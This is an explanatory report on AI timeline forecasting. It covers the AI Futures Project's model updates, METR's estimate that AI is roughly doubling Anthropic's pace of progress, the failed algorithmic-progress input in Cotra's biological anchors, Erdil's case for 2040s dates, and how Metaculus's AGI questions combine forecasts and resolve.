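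Newspapers took the year 2034 from the December model, and some still repeat it. It is the model's date for superintelligence, its last milestone, and was never the group's date for the Automated Coder. According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, the model's website has since switched its default inputs from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce public confusion.

In the April update, both forecasters moved their dates for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. METR had revised its measurements, and new models such as Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Ten doublings take 15 months less at 4 months each than at 5.5. The AI Futures Project also cited the commercial success of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which was bringing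 in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

In August, Kokotajlo's median moved earlier again, supported in part by a comparison of events with *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

In their August forecasts, the three authors nearly agreed about how soon the Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and Lifland gave it the same chance by June 2027. They disagreed mostly about how long it might take if the current approach runs into trouble. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070.

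Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group's documentation implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, but some authors were already assuming there would be none. A small part of any change in the dates between April and August could therefore come from the change in assumptions.

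### METR's report and the move to 2027

The November update is larger than it looks, even though Kokotajlo's date was 2027 in both August and November. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder, and in August Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The METR estimate behind this change came from eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, when METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

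#### What METR measured

The published estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was "around twice" as fast, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

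Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9. If the calculation includes models from all developers, the result falls to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. That argument fails once the newer internal models are included.

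METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to check. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but it thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. A speed-up can also come from something other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, whose scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models.

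Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

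The measurements are also weighted toward tasks with clear answers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) says it is unclear how well they apply to messier work, though he still finds the central result significant.

#### From 2x to 1.7x

Lifland and colleagues needed the part of the speed-up that comes from AI, because that is what their model predicts. They put it at 1.7x. One simple way to get there is to treat the speed-up as a multiplier and attribute 80% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to AI:

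2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Taking 80% of the extra progress instead gives 1.8x, so the choice of method makes little difference. The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters more because, with the same 80%, an overall rate of 1.3x leaves about 1.2x for AI, and a rate of 3x leaves about 2.4x.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had assigned less than a 4% chance to an AI speed-up of 1.7x or more by November.

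It was so unlikely because the figure refers to the pace of AI progress as a whole. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of that pace would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the report and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument goes as follows:

- Progress comes from training compute and from better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the measured speed-up is itself uncertain.
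- Software research needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and labor is the only one that increases, the pace rises with the square root of labor. Labor therefore has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary increase might be about 10 times.

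Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. This is close to Cotra's result and roughly in line with Greenblatt's guess that making engineers ten times faster would add about 70% to the pace.

On the same assumptions, a speed-up of 1.7x requires four to six times as much research labor, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Kokotajlo's August inputs for the simple uplift model imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5x by November, and coding is just one part of research. Either AI was helping far more than the authors had thought, or labor affected progress differently than they had modeled.

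Others were also surprised, including Greenblatt, who according to Mowshowitz had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had estimated six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, that the speed-up was at least 1.5x.

#### From 1.7x to 2027

Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

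| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming software improvements alone can keep accelerating progress | During 2027 |
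| Keep only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |

In the last method, the authors discarded every run in which the AI speed-up in November 2026 did not match the estimate, and took the median of the rest. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research judgment of a median human researcher by September 2026, and further automation then sped up progress quickly. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the date moved later because the remaining runs accelerated less steeply.

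February 2027 deserves less weight than the other dates. The filter keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the model, then uses the same equations to project what happens next. The authors are still trying to work out why those equations failed to predict 1.7x. They also published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that the modeling might contain errors.

The dates in the table also confirm each other less than their closeness suggests, because most of them depend on information from Anthropic, including employees' impressions and the company's own account of its automation. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if AECI overstates recent progress, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

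But most of the simple methods leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so their forecasts could also be too late. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

The latest date in the table is mid-2028. That fits the view of Mowshowitz, who would be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher had appeared by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot.

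A forecaster who took the August model seriously should also hesitate to accept 1.7x at face value. When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance and the measurement is this uncertain, measurement error probably explains some of the surprise. If the true overall rate is near 1.3x, the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI's share is about what Greenblatt had expected, and the August dates need much less revision.

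## Cotra's and Erdil's reasons for later dates

Some individuals have also argued in detail for later dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the "biological anchors" report, which put transformative AI at about 2050. It was the leading forecast of its time, and others later used it to convert answers from a forecasting tournament into years. Cotra has since moved to much earlier dates, and one wrong input explains most of the original error. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two former Epoch AI researchers, argue separately for the 2040s because computing power is limited and ordinary office work is hard for machines.

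### How biological anchors led to 2050

Kurzweil had estimated when a cheap computer would match the brain's speed. Cotra estimated when a company could afford to train a system of that size, which takes vastly more computation than running it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains the method, which in outline is this:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does per second, and assume that a transformative model needs about as much.
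2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train that model with the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce this amount year by year, because better algorithms get the same result from less computation.
4. Project the price of computation and the largest sum anyone would spend on one model. The forecast is the year in which that sum buys enough.

Cotra used "transformative" to mean a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which might not require full AGI. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described the year when training a transformative model would become affordable as a proxy for when the change would arrive. She did not insist that one large trained model would cause the change, and she saw reasons it could come earlier or later.

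The second step is the most speculative. In simplified form, it is a product:

training computation = computation per second × seconds per training example × number of examples

A model that can learn from one-second examples needs 3,600 times less computation than one that needs hour-long examples. (The length of a training example is different from METR's time horizon.) Nobody knew which length was right, so Cotra spread her probability over several and added other biological comparisons. One was based on all the computation that animal brains did during evolution.

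Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 calculations. The middle of Cotra's range was roughly a trillion times higher.

### The input that failed

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) compares Cotra's model with what has happened since. Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Davidson's version added feedback from AI-assisted research and gave a median of 2043. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected it to make computation about 30% more effective each year, but the actual gain was about 200%, a tripling. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

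Other evidence supports the higher figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. They come from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei and a team led by Gundlach.

Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and found that the newest needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the best of 2012. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not yet work on one directly, as they can on a narrow benchmark. Later research suggested adjusting the rate up instead, because progress is much faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to improve, and matching AlexNet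 had become easy.

A simple calculation shows what this cost. It assumes steady growth from 2020 and a distance of twelve orders of magnitude:

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x, as Cotra assumed | 3.6x | 21.6 | About 2042 |
| 1.7x, as Hernandez and Brown found | 4.7x | 18.0 | 2038 |
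| 3.0x, as observed | 8.3x | 13.0 | 2033 |
| 3.0x, with the observed growth in computing power as well | 10.7x | 11.7 | About 2032 |

Correcting this one input moves the date by eight and a half years. Cotra's own downward adjustment accounts for three and a half of those years, and the choice of AlexNet accounts for the other five.

The first row gives 2042 rather than Cotra's published median of 2050 because it omits the slowdown in spending that Cotra expected once training runs became very expensive. A date of 2050 implies that effective compute grows by an average of only 2.5 times a year. If algorithmic progress contributes a factor of 3.0 a year instead of 1.3, that average rises to 5.8 and the date moves to 2036. In this version, the error therefore adds about 14 years, perhaps slightly more because growth is fastest in the early years. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put all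 the newer figures into it.

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," and she had spent less time on this input than on the other three main parts of her model. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for such inputs instead of ranges. titotal found the same fault in the AI Futures Project's 2025 model. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that most forecasters now consider likely.

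Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. As Alexander says, no such approach had appeared by early 2026. But Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, and this was a sound reason to expect an earlier date than Cotra's.

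The retrospective tests how fast AI developers are approaching the amount of training compute Cotra estimated they would need, but nobody can yet test that estimate. Alexander thinks the choice of anchor hardly matters because the high and low ones cancel out, which depends on Cotra having balanced them well. Going from one-second to one-hour training examples raises the estimate by three and a half orders of magnitude. That adds more than six years at the growth she assumed but three and a half at the observed growth, so an error in the anchor now shifts the forecast less than it would have in 2020.

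### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The most important reason was that Cotra came to think a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science. Part of the ten-year move therefore reflects an easier milestone, which also requires less training on long tasks, since code gives quick feedback and AI researchers can break much of their work into short pieces.

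She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in less than two years, but the larger error remained. A commenter on the two-year update asked whether she still assumed that algorithms took two and a half years to double in efficiency, when newer data suggested one year.

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, Cotra expected TED-AI, the top-expert milestone, "probably in the early 2030s". In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. She meant that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. In March she kept the 10% estimate and thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years.

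By then she had already corrected another forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that in January she expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by December. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 14.5 hours. In early March it corrected this to about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra raised her guess for December to more than 100. She had started from the trend since 2019, roughly two doublings a year. The doubling time during 2025 alone was three and a half months, which would have given a forecast of 54 hours. She had chosen a growth rate that was too low for the current frontier, as she had for algorithms in 2020.

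She also doubts that very long tasks are a separate obstacle. Most software projects that take months consist of many shorter jobs, so AI agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much larger projects by dividing them up. She expects this to work only partly, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

### Erdil's revenue trend

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in the same month, Erdil gave 2045 as his date for AI that can do everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI, largely agreed but took five years or 20% off Erdil's timeline, which gives 2040 or 2041.

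Neither Cotra nor Erdil seems to have published a new date in 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares forecasts up to April 2026 and puts both at the late end of its list. It also names Besiroglu as an exception to the general shift toward earlier dates between 2023 and 2025.

Both left Epoch AI in 2025 for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work across the economy, as Fortune reported. Their late dates therefore do not come from a lack of interest in automation, and the commercial incentives that might lead AI executives to give early dates apply to them too.

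Erdil's first argument is that people who expect AGI within a few years seldom say which trend they are extending. No benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work. He prefers to extend the trend in revenue, because customers pay only for what is useful to them, and he uses NVIDIA's because it covers most of the industry. He estimates that the world's wages for remote work total about $20 trillion a year. NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level in seven to eight years if it kept growing at a constant percentage rate.

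Erdil expects growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. NVIDIA's revenue had been rising by a fairly constant amount each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. In his preferred curve, the growth rate falls by 30% with every doubling.

He says the exact percentage does not matter and any slowdown puts the date decades away. A rough calculation does not support this. Suppose revenue starts at $100 billion, about what customers spent on NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024, and the first doubling takes a year.

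| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 years |
| 10% | 11 years |
| 20% | 18 years |
| 30% | 33 years |

A mild slowdown adds only three years, so the late date depends on growth slowing fairly sharply.

The threshold is also open to question because it depends on AI earning about as much as the people it replaces. If AI did the same work at a small fraction of the cost and competition kept prices low, it could automate all remote work while earning far less than $20 trillion. Erdil replies that AI will not be that cheap.

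### Moravec's paradox and the supply of computing power

Moravec's paradox is the observation that some tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, are easy for machines, while some that people do without effort, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard for machines. The usual explanation is that evolution had a very long time to improve perception and movement and almost none to improve arithmetic. Erdil concludes that AI's advantage in speed and cost should keep shrinking as it takes on work that suits the human brain better. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does.

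He therefore assumes that the first AI able to do all remote work will need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. At 10^15 calculations per second for each brain, all of humanity comes to about 10^25. At the end of 2024 NVIDIA's data-center chips could do 4 × 10^21, the equivalent of four million people. Erdil projects that in 20 years a dollar will buy 3 × 10^20 calculations. If the world then spends $10 trillion a year, it gets:

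3 × 10^20 × 10^13 / (3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 10^26 calculations per second

This is ten times the human total, and Erdil considers it a natural point for AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance.

On his own figures, however, AI would match the human total some years before that. The supply has to grow 2,500-fold from its level at the end of 2024. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin's July 2026 review for 80,000 Hours, reports that the world's AI computing power is tripling every year. At that pace it would match all human brains in early 2032. Wiblin doubts the pace can last beyond about 2030, because by then AI will be using a very large share of the chips and memory that factories produce. If growth fell to 50% a year from 2030, AI would match the human total in late 2035, still ten years before Erdil's median.

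All of this assumes that the comparison with brains is sound. Erdil accepts that developers can train an AI once and run many copies, and that companies would use scarce chips to replace their most productive workers first, but he argues that these advantages already exist and had not made AI unusually productive. In early 2025 the industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-class chip, close to world economic output per person, and the figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release.

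### Experiments, data and broad deployment

The AI Futures Project's early dates depend on AI speeding up AI research before it can do most other jobs. Erdil thinks this is unlikely. Researchers' work is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it may be about as hard as automating remote work in general. Research also needs real-world data and computing power for experiments, and shortages of both would soon slow down a million automated researchers.

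His third reason also applies to the corrected version of Cotra's model. Many algorithmic improvements seem to work only at large scale, and researchers need large experiments to find them. If so, the threefold yearly gain depends partly on growth in computing power. A forecaster who multiplies the two as if they were independent will overestimate progress once the chip supply grows more slowly.

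Erdil does expect an explosive feedback loop eventually, but a broad one in which AI does much of the economy's work and the proceeds pay for more chips, power stations and data. This loop can start only after AI is widely used, so it cannot make wide use come sooner. Its effects could come later still. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gave his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060.

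Erdil called his arguments against a software-only loop "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within the decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the supply of chips no more than doubled.

The strongest reply is that AI may not have to do every part of a researcher's job. Cotra argued in 2022 that automating most of the tasks is enough to speed up the whole field, and that faster progress then helps with the remaining tasks. AIs that do research might also be much better than the people they replace, and choose experiments that use less computing power. Erdil mostly treats them as equal to human workers in his calculation.

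### How the premises have fared in 2026

Erdil did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate much until AI had automated a large part of the economy. The clearest evidence against his view is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But a twofold speedup is still far below a tenfold one, and METR's estimate has a wide margin of error.

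The evidence so far also goes against Erdil's view of revenue. In a 2023 discussion, he imagined single AI companies earning about $30 billion a year a decade later. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May 2026, and Wiblin calculates that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew at an annual rate of 700% over about six months. But the internet companies in Erdil's comparison doubled their revenue for ten years before slowing down, so one very good year doesn't rule out a similar pattern.

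His expectation about costs fits the evidence from software poorly. Redwood Research found that AI completes METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has stayed level as the tasks have become longer. If AI did all remote work at 3% of today's wages, it would cost $600 billion a year instead of $20 trillion. But AI is strongest at software, and a shortage of chips could raise the price.

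There are signs of such a shortage. The rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, although the price of computing power had fallen by about 30% a year over the previous decade. This weakens Erdil's claim that AI does not earn more per chip as it improves, but it supports his more important claim that computing power is the scarce input. The number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year.

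Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without a comparable increase in speed, which also suggests that labor was not the main constraint. Wiblin adds a researcher's remark that what took a year of a doctorate ten years ago now takes an afternoon, yet the field has advanced at about the same pace. He thinks a company that replaced all its staff with AI might only double its rate of progress or might increase it twentyfold.

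Erdil's point about messy work has held up best. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which AI runs a vending machine for profit, the best models made about $10,000 by mid-2026, up from $1,000 a year earlier. Its designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also forgot orders and bought 120 eggs even though the kitchen had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

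Ryan Greenblatt sees a similar divide within programming. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people years, provided that a computer can easily check the result and the work needs few new ideas. But he put the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about twice his earlier estimate.

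AI is improving at both kinds of work, and Wiblin knows of no test that shows whether the gap between them is closing. In July he moved his own dates about a year earlier, but he still saw a real chance that full automation of AI research would take until the mid-2030s. If training on tasks with checkable answers also makes AI better at running a café, Erdil's date is probably much too late. If it doesn't, companies will need other data and slower experiments for most jobs, as Erdil expected.

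## The Metaculus crowd forecast

The Metaculus date summarizes the forecasts of about 1,900 people, rather than a single argument that readers can check step by step, like Cotra's or Erdil's. Its meaning therefore depends on how the site combines those forecasts and on exactly what the question requires.

### From 1,900 forecasts to one date

A forecaster on Metaculus uses sliders to draw a probability distribution over possible dates, combining up to five bell-shaped curves. The site merges everyone's distributions into one and displays the median of the result.

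Recent forecasts count for far more than old ones. Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the nth one a weight proportional to e^√n. If all 1,900 people still have a standing forecast, the newest 60 carry half the total weight, the newest 200 carry about 90%, and the oldest 1,000 carry less than 0.001%.

As a rule of thumb, when N people have forecast, it takes about √N new or revised forecasts to change the result substantially. For 1,900 people, that is about 44. When one of the site's AGI questions had 298 forecasters, almost 18 new forecasts came in within a week, and the median moved from 2043 to 2039.

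Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and forecast. The crowd forecast leaves out bots by default and gives no extra weight to people with a good record. Metaculus used to publish a second forecast that weighted people by their record, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the weighted forecast was only slightly more accurate, with a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary crowd forecast.

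80,000 Hours worries instead that the people who answer these questions seem unusually interested in AI. The recency weights may make this worse, since the people who follow AI news most closely probably update their forecasts most often.

### Two questions and their requirements

Metaculus has two questions about general AI, both open since 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the weaker one, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) is the stronger one. Newspapers and other forecasters usually quote the stronger question. Each requires a single system to meet four criteria.

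| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional fields |
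| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first try |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

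The stronger question once required at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as a 90% average, and Manifold still uses that wording. By March 2026 the 75% minimum had been dropped and only the 90% average remained, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

A single system must meet all the requirements, so developers cannot just combine four specialized programs. The system has to be integrated enough, for example, to explain its answers on the knowledge test or report its progress while it builds the car. *None of these indicators actually imply*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a loophole in this rule for the weaker question. A company could fine-tune one language model on exactly the listed tasks. The result would count as a single system, though it might be worse than before at everything else.

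The stronger question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that an existing system meets the requirements, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date will be the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, which may be well before the decision. The September announcements by Huang and Brockman do not settle the question, because neither mentioned these requirements.

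The requirements make a large difference to the date. Between July and October 2026, Metaculus gave a median of 3 September 2027 for the weaker question and, at the same time, 8 November 2030 for the stronger one. The median answer to a third question, on how long after the weaker milestone the first superintelligent AI will appear, was 28 months. Adding this to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the stronger question's date. Adding medians is a rough method, and only 357 people answered the third question. Still, the comparison suggests that many forecasters expect the car and the other formal requirements to delay the stronger question's resolution after AI has become extremely capable.

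### Why four requirements take longer than one

A system has to meet all four requirements, so the question stays open until the slowest one is done. Suppose that the four are independent and that each has the same chance of being within reach by a given year. With invented numbers:

| By the end of | Chance for each requirement | Chance for all four |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 6% |
| 2030 | 70% | 24% |
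| 2032 | 84% | 50% |
| 2035 | 90% | 66% |

The last column is the middle one raised to the fourth power, and 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50. A forecaster whose median for each requirement is 2028 should therefore answer 2032.

Real requirements are not independent, because one advance in AI can help with several of them. Suppose that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each requirement has a 98% chance by 2032, and if it is slow, each has a 70% chance. The average is still 84%, but the chance for all four rises:

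½ × 0.98⁴ + ½ × 0.70⁴ ≈ 0.58

If the four always arrived together, the chance would be the full 84%, and the list would cause no delay at all.

The delay also shrinks as developers meet the requirements. With two left, each needs only a 71% chance of being met for the chance of meeting both to reach 50%. If one requirement is far behind the others, the date for meeting all of them is almost the same as the date for meeting that one.

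### The model car

In late 2026 the list is probably close to that last case. AI has passed the knowledge test. A separate Metaculus question on it, isinlor's *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), resolved with a date of 20 June 2025.

The programming test should no longer be difficult either. APPS has introductory, interview and competition levels, and AI agents now complete software tasks that take engineers many hours. There may be no published score, though, because developers have moved on to harder tests. Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark* (2022) covered only the easiest level. It closed in September 2025 and was still unresolved in 2026.

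The Turing test is harder to judge. One successful demonstration is enough, but someone has to organize it with judges who know how to expose a machine. A company that sells AI to businesses has little reason to train a model to pass as human for two hours. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that even the milder version is the hardest part of the weaker question, because no other requirement involves an opponent.

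That leaves the car, which is the likeliest last obstacle because robotics lags behind the rest of AI.

A rough calculation supports this. On the question about Kurzweil's bet, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that AI passes a long Turing test before 2030. Suppose that the same figure holds for the stronger question's test by April 2030, and that the knowledge and programming requirements are no longer in doubt. April 2030 is the stronger question's current median, so the chance that AI meets all its requirements by then is 50%. If passing the Turing test and meeting the robot requirement are independent, the chance of meeting the robot requirement is 0.50 / 0.85, or 59%. If they are strongly correlated, it could be as low as 50%. Either way, the robot requirement accounts for most of the doubt about 2030. The bet's test is easier, so the chance of passing the stronger question's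 test may be below 85%, and the conversation test would then account for more of the doubt.

It is unclear, however, how many forecasters have read the requirements. Those who haven't are presumably giving a date for AGI as they imagine it, and their answers go into the same median.

### The median since 2020

| Date of the forecast | Median, stronger question | Quartiles | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
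| 2020 | About 2070 | – | 50 years |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 and April 2038 | 5 years |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 and June 2045 | 7½ years |
| Mid-March 2026 | September 2032 | – | 6½ years |
| Spring 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 and June 2041 | 7 years |
| July to October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 and October 2036 | 4 years |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | – | Just over 3 years |

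Most of the 40-year fall between 2020 and 2025 came in 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. For the weaker question, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020.

The crowd reversed direction in 2025, when its median for the stronger question shifted later by more than three years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Amodei also moved their dates later that year. Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026, which FutureSearch links to rapid progress at Anthropic. This shift started late on Metaculus, where the median was still February 2033 in the spring.

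The December median is 15 April 2030, only 11 days later than the early 2025 median of 4 April 2030. In the almost two years between those forecasts, the median moved three years away and then returned. The uncertainty has narrowed, with the quartiles eleven and a half years apart in early 2025 and eight and a half years apart in the latest forecast that shows them.

In early 2025, the Metaculus median for the weaker question was 2026, about a year away. By spring 2026 it was June 2028, about two years away, so the forecast date had moved later by more than the time that had passed. The median then moved earlier, to September 2027. One version of the question's requirements allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web probably exceeds that limit. A rule like that can keep a question open long after AI has acquired the ability the question was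 meant to test.

The crowd has reacted only mildly to the latest news. Its median for the stronger question is seven months earlier than it was between July and October, although the question's page lists the November update by Lifland and colleagues among the factors that bring the date closer.

### Old entries and distant rewards

People often complain that forecasters on long-running questions enter a forecast once and never return, and Metaculus acknowledges the problem. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button for renewing a forecast without changing it, and the site now withdraws forecasts automatically once 10% of a question's lifetime has passed. Automatic withdrawal has no effect yet on the stronger question, whose listed closing date in October 2025 was December 2199, because 10% of its lifetime is about 18 years.

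The recency weights are a much better answer to the concern about old forecasts. A forecast from 2021 has almost no influence today unless the forecaster has renewed it, so old entries cannot be what keeps the date in 2030. But the same weights mean that a few dozen recent visitors determine the date. Many of them probably came because of news, and people who update after a striking announcement may not be typical of the 1,900 forecasters. A sudden move of a year or so therefore deserves less attention than one that lasts for several months.

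The other complaint is that nobody gains much from being right about a distant event. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes it possible to work out how little. A forecaster's score depends on the logarithm of the probability density they gave to the correct date, averaged over the whole time from the question's opening to its planned closing. If the event happens early, all the remaining time counts as zero. Suppose that someone joins in December 2026, predicts April 2030 as precisely as the site allows, and turns out to be right. The best possible score on a date question is 183 points, but this forecaster earns it for only 3.4 of 179 years:

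183 × 3.4 / 179 ≈ 3.5 points

The median score on questions with a numerical or date answer is 14. Metaculus counts the remaining time as zero because people could otherwise raise their scores by predicting an early arrival at first and a late one afterwards, whatever they believed.

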